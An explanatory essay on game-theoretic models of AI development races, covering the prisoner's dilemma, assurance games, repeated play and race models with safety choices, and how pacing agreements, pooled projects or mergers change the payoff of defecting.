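# Can cooperative AI development reduce the payoff of defecting to a race? What game-theoretic models show

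## The AI race as a game, and what it means to defect

An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) first, or to stay ahead once they have it. Racing developers give up some caution for speed, because the staff, money and time they spend testing one system cannot go toward making the next one stronger. They may therefore all prefer a slower, safer pace and still race, because none wants to slow down alone. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to state this problem exactly and study what would change it.

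In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report that the heads of other American AI firms voiced support and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on pacing, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms. The obstacle they identify is that a firm may refuse to slow down because it expects a rival to keep racing. A common pace will last only if the rival would gain too little from pressing ahead to make it worthwhile, and an agreement can change several of the things that determine this gain.

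### The players and their choices

Most formal models treat a developer as a single player with a single aim. Fudenberg and Koh model developers as profit-maximising firms, although they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) is an early account of this choice as companies face it. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote it while working at the AI company OpenAI. In their terms, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which includes testing its systems for safety and security and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project. It defects if it lets that investment drop. Cooperating companies may still compete as hard as before over research and products, provided that none of them gains ground by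 skimping on safety. For most of the argument, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, but use it as a worst case because they expect the other motives of the people who run and staff these companies to mostly favour caution.

States have more at stake than revenue. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a state as racing when the main aim of its AI policy is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI here means a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A racing state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors' developers. It hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control over others, and its worst outcome is that a hostile state gains one.

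A company or state defects when it abandons an agreed or expected restraint in order to develop faster than the others. In practice, defection is harder to identify. Askell and her co-authors concede that investment in safety comes in degrees, that a company may defect unintentionally because it did not foresee the consequences of low safety spending, and that rivals may be unable to tell whether one of them has kept an agreement.

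### Four payoffs and four games

The simplest model has two developers, each of which either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other has chosen. Game theorists write a developer's payoffs from the four possible outcomes as R, S, T and P. The table gives the payoffs of the developer whose choices are in the rows.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer cooperates** | R: both hold back | S: the developer holds back alone |
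| **Developer defects** | T: the developer races alone | P: both race |

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If the rival holds back, the developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A game with the ordering T > R > P > S is called a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

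The numbers matter less than their order, and other orders produce other games.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria with definite choices | A reading for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect | Each developer gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R above T and P, both above S | Both cooperate, or both defect | Each developer will adopt safe practice if it is confident that the other will too |
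| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One defects and the other yields | A race by both is so dangerous that each would sooner come second, but each hopes the other gives way |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both defect | Both developers prefer an open race to mutual restraint, for instance because neither believes in the danger |

An agreement has to do something different in each game. In an assurance game, it only has to convince each side that the other intends to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, sincere intentions don't help because each side would do better by breaking its word, so an agreement has to change the payoffs. In chicken, it has to settle who yields. In deadlock, the players have nothing to agree on until they value restraint more or fear the race more.

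Much of the argument over AI policy is a dispute over which of these games the developers are playing. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 as the view held by advocates of racing, and then reject it. A verbal description of a situation rarely settles which game applies. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match the entries of a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The 604 risks that involved strategic interaction fitted three games each on average. The matching was inclusive by design, so this figure probably overstates the ambiguity, but choosing one game still requires assumptions about the payoffs.

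### Temptation and fear

Two separate motives can push a developer to defect. Temptation (T − R) is what it gains by defecting instead of cooperating when the other developer cooperates. Fear (P − S) is what it loses by cooperating instead of defecting when the other defects. In the numerical example, temptation is 2 and fear is 1.

Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, sort two-player games by the signs of these two differences, on the assumption that both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both are positive the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only fear is positive it is an assurance game, and if only temptation is positive it is chicken. With neither, cooperation is the best choice whatever the other does. (Deadlock has both motives too, and differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that P exceeds R.)

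The distinction matters because a measure can reduce one motive without changing the other. A fine on whoever breaks an agreement lowers T and so reduces temptation, but it doesn't raise S, the payoff of the partner left behind. A promise to share technology with a partner that others have overtaken raises S and so reduces fear, but it doesn't change the profit from racing alone.

Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, found that temptation (which they call greed) and fear can also have different effects on the long-run level of cooperation. In their simulations, each organisation plays prisoner's dilemmas with its neighbours and then copies the most successful of them. The effects differed even though the model gave organisations no special sensitivity to either motive, and the result held on a real network of 2,400 large US corporations linked by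 shared directors. The simulations are a good reason to treat the two motives separately, but they are weak evidence about which matters more in AI, because AI has only a handful of developers and they try to anticipate one another.

How the motives combine depends on trust. Let p be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival cooperating. Askell and colleagues take cooperation to be rational if

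p × R + (1 − p) × S > p × T + (1 − p) × P.

From this they derive five factors that favour cooperation: high trust (a high p), a large shared gain from cooperating (a high R), a small loss if only the partner defects (a higher S), a small advantage from defecting while the partner cooperates (a lower T) and a large shared loss if everyone defects (a lower P). Legal liability for accidents lowers T and P, and customers who pay more for safe products raise R and S. Cooperation is harder when two front-runners are close together, because a small cut in safety work may then be enough to take the lead.

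Rearranging the inequality gives the expected gain from defecting as p times temptation plus (1 − p) times fear, and a developer should cooperate only when this sum is negative. In a prisoner's dilemma, temptation and fear are both positive, so no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice in a single encounter. With the numbers above, the gain from defecting is 1 + p, so a developer has more reason to race the more confident it is that its rival will cooperate. Askell and colleagues allow an exception to the claim that trust helps only for games of the chicken type, but the single-encounter prisoner's dilemma is also an exception.

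Once T falls below R, a developer's best choice depends on p, the probability that its rival will cooperate. If T is 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, cooperating is the better choice when p exceeds 1/2. If T is 2.5, p must exceed 2/3. The remaining reason to defect is fear that the rival will, and raising S weakens it. With T at 2, raising S from 0 to 0.5 lowers the required p from 1/2 to 1/3. An agreement that removes the temptation to defect may still collapse on a rumour if members would lose heavily when a rival defects.

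### Repeated play and the grim trigger

Developers release one system after another and can respond to what the others did last time, so they can sustain restraint even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

The simplest strategy for deterring defection in a repeated game is the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other first defects, then never cooperates again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that the mathematician John Nash described it in the early 1950s, in comments on one of the first experiments with the game. Whether the threat works depends on how much weight a player gives the future. This weight, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1, and the player multiplies payoffs by it once more for each successive round. It can express impatience, the chance that the game will continue for another round, or both.

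Suppose that both developers follow the grim trigger. One that goes on cooperating receives R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

One that defects receives T once and P in every later round, worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

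δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the temptation. The denominator is the drop from the one good round to the bad ones that follow it.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 1/2. If an agreement cuts T to 4, the threshold falls to 1/3. For a developer with a weight on the future of 0.4, permanent cooperation is worth 5, while defecting is worth about 5.7 when T is 5 and about 4.7 when T is 4. The cut therefore makes cooperation the better choice, even though the developer is no more patient than before. If T drops below 3, say to 2, the threshold becomes negative and any weight on the future is enough to sustain cooperation. The game becomes an assurance game, in which a developer that expects its rival to show restraint has no reason to defect even in a single round.

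S does not appear in the condition because the condition applies to a player deciding whether to abandon cooperation that is already under way, while the rival is still cooperating. Fear matters earlier, when the players decide whether to start cooperating, and again whenever one of them suspects the other.

The condition shows only that cooperation can last, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the same repeated game. Under the grim trigger, one false alarm ends cooperation for good. The threat of punishment must also be believable. It is believable in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player whose rival races does better by racing too, but not in chicken, where a player would rather yield than carry out a punishment that endangers both players.

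A harder question for AI is whether developers care enough about future rounds to cooperate now. If everyone knows which round is the last, players have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. People in long experiments with a fixed end seldom behave this way until the final few rounds, but a contest for a decisive strategic advantage has something like a last round, since a winner need not care how the losers respond. Askell and colleagues think the race may instead be perpetual, with developers trying to stay ahead and no finish line. They add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single encounter and so weaken the incentive to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh replace the fixed rounds with continuous time and a growing risk of disaster, and find conditions under which pacing is an equilibrium.

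### What cooperative development is meant to change

Partners can cooperate by keeping to a common pace, pooling their work in one project, or distributing development among themselves. Each approach affects the four payoffs differently.

Under a common pace, every developer keeps its own laboratory and agrees to limit how fast its most advanced systems improve. The main purpose is to raise R by giving safety work time to keep up, which makes disaster less likely. Raising R can lower the threshold more than an equal cut in T. In the numerical example, raising R from 3 to 4 while T stays at 5 lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/4. T also falls if the others can see a breach early and return to full speed before the defector has built much of a lead. But each partner keeps everything it needs to race, and one that keeps holding back after the others stop doing so is as exposed as it would have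 been without an agreement.

In a pooled project, the partners build advanced AI together and share the result. This raises R because they stop duplicating work and each has a claim on the result, whoever contributes the decisive idea. A partner that leaves gives up that claim and its access to the joint resources, which should lower T. Those who remain still have the project, which raises S. But T may rise if the departing partner takes what it has learned from the others. OpenAI made a related but one-sided pledge in 2018 that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". If rivals had believed the pledge, a project in the lead would have had less reason to hurry, but the pledge left OpenAI to judge which projects qualified.

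Distributed development divides the means of building advanced AI, such as chips, data centres or stages of the work, so that no partner holds everything a fast project requires. It mainly lowers T, the payoff from defecting while others cooperate, because a defector keeps only its own part and has to replace the rest before it can race. It also raises S, the payoff from cooperating while another defects, because the remaining partners still control what the defector lacks. If replacing the missing parts is slow and costly enough, T falls below R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If the defector can buy them elsewhere within weeks, T stays nearly as high as before.

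## How the winner's advantage and the shared risk decide whether defection pays

A developer that defects while the others cooperate is more likely to finish first, but it also makes a disaster more likely. Whether T exceeds R therefore depends mainly on the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to finish first than to see a rival finish first safely, and on the expected loss from a disaster that would ruin winner and loser alike. Analysts disagree about both quantities, and so about which game the developers are playing. Most of them treat the developers as states, and the prize is usually AGI or artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task.

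### The dispute over the prize and the danger

The case for racing starts from how much the winner stands to gain. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay of August 2026, quotes two versions of this case and disputes both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments which take AI seriously enough to worry about safety will also realise that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. In a tight race, he expects any arms control agreement to be very unstable, because each side will want to break out and will fear that the other is about to. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons. A state can build a bomb without using it, and its rivals don't attack because it could retaliate. In his view, building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a state that hasn't built one has nothing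 to retaliate with. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the size of the prize is a reason not to race. Like the advocates of racing, they assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. To be decisive, the advantage would have to come suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual gain, and it would have to overcome a nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore have reason to see the project as a threat to its existence and to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. The racing state could not count on its rivals' ignorance, because states are assumed to understand the stakes and a project of this scale is unlikely to stay secret. If the rivals held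 back because they expected to win themselves, the racing state's victory would be in doubt.

Katzke and Futerman derive two more dangers from the same assumption. If a state lost control of a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces, the system would threaten that state too. Control is also hardest to keep when capability grows fast enough to give a decisive advantage. If the state did keep control, the few people directing the system would have enough power at home to undermine a democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma (another name for the assurance game), in which each would race only if it expected others to. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

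These dangers lower T, because a state racing alone faces them too. An advocate of racing can accept this and reply that T may still exceed R. That depends on how large the dangers are compared with the prize, and the assumption that makes the dangers so large also makes the prize large.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would let one state dominate the rest. An AI system might have to be far ahead of its rivals, and such a lead would be hard to build and keep, partly because rivals could steal the model. They report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five is enough to stop theft by the best-resourced states. A rival that expects to lose can also sabotage the leader. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, might open a large lead, but it would also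 make loss of control more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI couldn't use the advantage. They don't consider these arguments conclusive, since AI may also help the leader improve its security.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute another of the advocates' arguments, that slowing down gains little safety because researchers need advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. They answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Technical safety research also addresses only some of the dangers. A state whose AI does what its designers intend may still misuse it, provoke a preventive war or gradually give up power to its machines.

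They make their case through three changes to the advocates' prisoner's dilemma, in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. The dangers of an open race lower P to 1, doubts about a decisive advantage lower T to 3, and the benefits of cooperation and deterrence raise R to 5. The result is an assurance game. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but applying the changes in order shows how each argument affects the incentive to race. The dangers of an open race reduce fear (P − S) but leave temptation (T − R) at 1. Doubts about the prize reduce temptation to 0, which makes racing alone as good as mutual restraint. Racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint only when R rises, and that assumes cooperation would deliver the benefits that its critics doubt.

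Fear remains at 1 even in the final version, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race whatever happened. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a state makes its rival less likely to race by holding back and may start the race it fears by racing itself.

### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. It puts the danger and the prize into the same formula so that their sizes can be compared. The model builds on a 2016 one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but allows a disaster to be worse than losing the race.

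| Quantity | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap, Δ | How far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard | 0 for equal states, with no upper limit |
| Winner's advantage, W | How much less a safe loss is worth than a safe win: the win pays 1 and the loss 1 − W | 0 to 1 |
| Cost of disaster, C | What each state loses if the winner's ASI escapes control, where 1 is the value of a safe win | No upper limit |
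| Uncertainty, σ | How far the winner is unpredictable from capability alone | Above 0 |
| Safety level, s | The chance that the winner keeps control of its ASI | 1 if it paused, 0.85 if it raced |

A state's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where s is its own safety level and s′ is its rival's. Racing makes victory more likely, as though the state had added 0.15 to its capability. When σ is 0.1, a state that races alone against an equal wins 82% of the time.

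In this model, a pause is temporary because one state eventually builds ASI safely and wins even if both pause. The model therefore describes a shared pace of development better than a permanent ban.

Depending on these values, the states are in one of four "worlds". In *safe harmony*, disaster would be so harmful that both pause. In *preemption*, both race because they fear a rival's victory more than a disaster. Preemption is typical of nearly equal states and includes the prisoner's dilemma. *Trust* is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if the other does and to race if the other races. In *subversion*, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

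Subversion cannot arise between equal states, so two values of C mark the boundaries between the other worlds. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these boundaries:

| W | σ | Preemption if C is below | Trust if C is between | Safe harmony if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.59 and 8.86 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 and 5.91 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 and 2.16 | 2.16 |

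A smaller winner's advantage lowers both boundaries, because a state loses less if its rival finishes first. Greater uncertainty, σ, also lowers them, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. If only one of two equal states races, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts its chance of winning from 82% to 68%. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build ASI at all. But in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how hard it is to predict which one. To represent the chance that ASI is impossible, they would need to add an outcome in which nobody wins.

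### A simplified calculation

If we assume that the states are equal and that a state racing alone always wins, the model is simple enough to work by hand. It is a simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, and the two converge as σ falls to zero.

If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win worth 1 and a safe loss worth 1 − W. Mutual restraint therefore pays

R = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − W) = 1 − W/2.

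A lone racer wins for certain, with an 85% chance of keeping control and a 15% chance of disaster:

T = 0.85 − 0.15C.

Defection pays while T is greater than R, which means while

C < (W/2 − 0.15) / 0.15.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), a state gains by defecting unless it thinks a disaster would be at least 2.33 times as bad as a safe victory is good. This limit falls to 1.33 at W = 0.7 and to zero at W = 0.3, where a state never gains by defecting, however mild the disaster.

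The value of C depends on how a state compares disaster with defeat. When W is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −C. A state that considers domination by its rival as bad as extinction therefore sets C at 0 and defects. The hard-line case for racing makes sense if a state values the outcomes this way.

If the rival is already racing, however, a state that joins the race gets P = 0.85(1 − W/2) − 0.15C, and one that pauses gets S = 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C. The difference, P − S, is 0.425W. C cancels because the winner will have raced either way, so the chance of disaster is 15% whatever this state does. The state therefore prefers to race whenever W is above zero.

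Lowering W can thus remove temptation but only reduce fear. The table shows both for C = 2, along with how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint for pausing to be its better choice.

| W | Temptation (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.43 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 0.7 | −0.10 | 0.30 | Assurance game | About 75% |
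| 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.13 | Assurance game | About 30% |

Suppose the rivals agree to share some of the gains from AI, which lowers W from 1 to 0.7. Neither now wants to defect if it expects the other to keep the agreement. But a state that sees only a 70% chance of its rival keeping the agreement will still race. Lowering W further still helps, because each state will then keep the agreement with less confidence that its rival will do the same.

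In the full model, fear can also disappear. A state that pauses against a racer still has some chance of winning, and because its own ASI would be safe, pausing reduces the risk of disaster for both states. With σ at 0.1 and W at 1, the pausing state's chance of winning is only 18%, so C has to reach 8.86 before pausing is the better choice against a racer.

### What other models add

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar threshold in a different way. In the essay's model, nothing happens if neither side builds ASI. A side that builds alone gains g if it keeps control and loses d if it does not. If the chance of losing control is q, building alone is worth (1 − q)g − qd, which is positive only while

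q < g / (g + d).

If doom is as bad as victory is good, the risk must reach 50%, roughly Ash's figure, to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%.

With a 15% risk, disaster must be at least 5.67 times as bad as victory is good for defection not to pay. This is equivalent to the limit of 2.33 in the simplified calculation. When W is 1, mutual restraint is worth 0.5, so victory leaves a state 0.5 better off and disaster leaves it 0.5 + C worse off. If C is 2.33, the loss from disaster is 5.67 times the gain from victory. The match adds little independent support, because both calculations assume that a lone racer always wins and that mutual restraint carries no risk.

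The essay and Roussel and colleagues' model differ on what happens under restraint. In the essay, nobody builds ASI, so a state's fear of losing doesn't affect its temptation to build alone. In the model, one state still ends up ahead, so a state that fears losing values restraint less and is more tempted to defect. Partners who keep developing AI at a common pace therefore have a reason to reduce W that partners in a lasting ban do not.

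One reader of the essay objected that victory might be at least as good as doom would be bad, for someone who values what the winner could do with the resources of the universe. The reader added that a leader might hope to avoid dying of old age by building ASI quickly. Either view raises g, and so raises the risk that a state would accept. The author replied that government leaders are unlikely to be thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies may be.

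Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, drop the assumption that a lone racer always wins. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. Both pay a shared cost c if either accelerates. In their model,

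temptation = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, and fear = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when temptation is positive and an assurance game, a type of coordination game, when it is negative. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.25, fear is 1.5. With c at 1, temptation is 0.5 and both countries race. If c rises to 2, temptation falls to −0.5, but fear is still 1.5. Narrowing the gap between A and B reduces both temptation and fear. If B rises to 6, for example, fear falls to 1.

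The shared cost has no effect on fear because one accelerating country is enough to incur the full cost. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer made disaster more likely. Fear would then fall by the amount the second racer added to the expected cost. Whether two hurried projects are much more dangerous than one therefore matters a great deal to a state deciding how to respond to a defector.

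They also consider a longer race in which AGI may arrive in any round. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. If each country keeps to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p) / p) × temptation < the interim gain from restraint.

The interim gain is what a country earns in a round without AGI when both countries hold back, minus what it would earn by accelerating alone. This gain may be negative, since a country that accelerates alone may have better products to sell long before AGI arrives. At p = 0.95 the temptation counts for about a nineteenth of its full size, while at p = 0.5 it counts in full. An agreement that depends on interim gains may therefore hold while AGI seems distant and fail as AGI approaches. If the shared cost has already made the temptation negative, countries have more reason to hold back as AGI approaches.

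Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play in a second RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his model of the United States and China, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium of a single encounter is mutual sabotage. He then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each worsens competition and instability. Repeated play can sustain cooperation through the threat of punishment, but a decisive weapon or a successful first strike could leave the victim of a defection unable to punish. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation when he adds cumulative risks such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.

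### Assumed numbers and perceived risks

The 15% risk in Roussel and colleagues' model is a judgement informed by surveys. They cite median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction, and a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to comparably severe outcomes. These figures describe the danger from advanced AI in general, whereas the risk in the model is meant to be the extra danger a state creates by racing instead of pausing.

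Whether defection pays depends on the risk assumed for racing. In the simplified calculation with W = 1, defection pays while C is below 9 if racing carries a 5% risk, below 2.33 if the risk is 15%, and below 0.67 if it is 30%. The full model is less sensitive to this assumption, because a smaller cut in safety also produces less speed. With σ at 0.1, its limits for equal states are 2.93, 1.59 and 0.58.

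Perfect safety is harder to assume for partners who keep developing AI together than for partners who pause. Suppose that developing at a common pace leaves a 5% risk of disaster, while racing alone still carries 15%. In the simplified calculation, the limit on C at W = 1 then rises from 2.33 to 3.75. At W = 0.3, where defection never paid before, it now pays when C is below about 0.43. The difference between the two risks is what deters a defector, so partners who warn about AI but do little to make their own development safer will deter defection less than the total danger suggests.

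States also act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of a disaster is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This is good evidence of growing concern but weak evidence about C, which measures how a government weighs disaster against victory. Signs that AI is becoming more powerful may also convince governments that the prize is larger, as Aschenbrenner expected. In the simplified calculation, a rise in W from 0.7 to 1 raises the limit by 1, so the perceived cost of disaster would have to grow by the full value of a safe victory to keep pace.

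Two governments may also read the same evidence differently. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the risks and benefits alike, and Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C. Suppose instead that W is 1 and one state estimates C at 3 and the other at 1. In the simplified calculation, the less worried state gains by racing whatever its rival does. The more worried state would prefer mutual restraint, but it would rather race than be left behind, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. The less worried government's choice therefore determines the outcome, and evidence of danger that convinces only the other government cannot prevent the race. An agreement that begins with both sufficiently worried can also end when one lowers its estimate, even if the danger has not changed.

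## Cutting safety to finish first, and what merging teams changes

The models described so far assume a fixed level of danger from racing, such as 15%. In a real race, developers decide how many precautions to drop, and their decision may depend on how many rivals they have and how close those rivals are. Two-player games also can't represent several teams merging into fewer, which is an obvious remedy.

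### A race in which teams choose how safe to be

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) make safety a choice and let the number of teams vary, in a model that Roussel and colleagues later adapted. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the other teams' precautions don't affect the risk.

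A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the same as the winner's advantage, W, with the cost of disaster, C, set to 0.

The upper limit on capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting safety. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. That gain seldom decides the race if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but nearly always does if they range from 0 to 0.1.

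In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because groups knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

Suppose that every team chooses the same s, so that each wins with probability 1/n, and that one team then cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

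se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

This holds while µ is below en, and the risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

The number of teams matters because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins. One team among many rarely wins, so it loses little by being careless, yet a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning as much as it would with fewer rivals. A merger makes each remaining team more likely to have its AI used, which gives it more reason to make that AI safe. Shared aims reduce what a team gains by winning instead of a rival. Mergers and shared aims both raise the level of safety that teams choose in their own interest, without enforcement.

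The table uses µ = 1. It also shows what happens if the teams agree on complete safety and one secretly breaks the agreement, cutting its precautions by whatever amount maximizes its payoff. The payoffs follow from the model's assumptions, though Armstrong and colleagues don't calculate them.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if all race | P: all race | R: all keep complete safety | T: best breach while others keep it |
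|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No breach pays |

With five hostile teams, a team that breaks the agreement does best by cutting safety to about 0.6, which raises its chance of winning from 20% to 59% and its payoff by about 80%. With two hostile teams, it does best by cutting safety to about 0.82, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 67% and its payoff by only 9%. Merging five teams into two therefore removes most of the temptation to break the agreement and lowers the risk in an open race from 0.80 to 0.50. If enmity also falls to 0.5, the temptation disappears and the teams choose complete safety without an agreement.

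These figures overstate the merger's benefit in one respect, because they are payoffs per team and a merged team has to divide its payoff among its members. Averaged over the original five teams, complete safety is still worth 0.20 each, so the merger adds nothing if every team would have chosen complete safety anyway. It helps if they would have raced, because it raises the average payoff of an open race from 0.04 to 0.10 per original team. The figures may also understate the benefit, since the model draws a merged team's capability from the same range as a small team's and leaves out whatever the partners gain by combining their staff and computers. Finally, the model takes the merger as given, while a real joint project needs rules that keep its members from leaving.

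### What teams know about one another

The risk falls to zero in the last row only because the teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's.

With private information, a team of capability x chooses

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

or complete safety if x is larger than the denominator. A team that knows it is weak cuts more corners, since it is unlikely to win otherwise. A strong team can afford more caution, but even a team with the highest possible capability chooses µ/(en − e + 1), which is never more than the µ/(en) that every uninformed team chooses. Writing K for en − e + 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) when µ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

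With public information, the result depends on Δ, the leader's margin in capability over the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile if s − Δ exceeds s(1 − e), which means if s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

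s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if Δ is at least e. This is the most cautious it can be without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. A leader only 0.1 ahead of a fully hostile rival keeps just a tenth of the possible precautions. Averaged over all possible margins, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is e or more, the term (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) is added to it.

At µ = 1 the formulas give these risks:

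| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Merging teams and halving enmity lower the risk in every column, but informed teams still face a risk of around one half. AI companies today publish test results and constantly compare their models, so the public column is probably closest to their situation.

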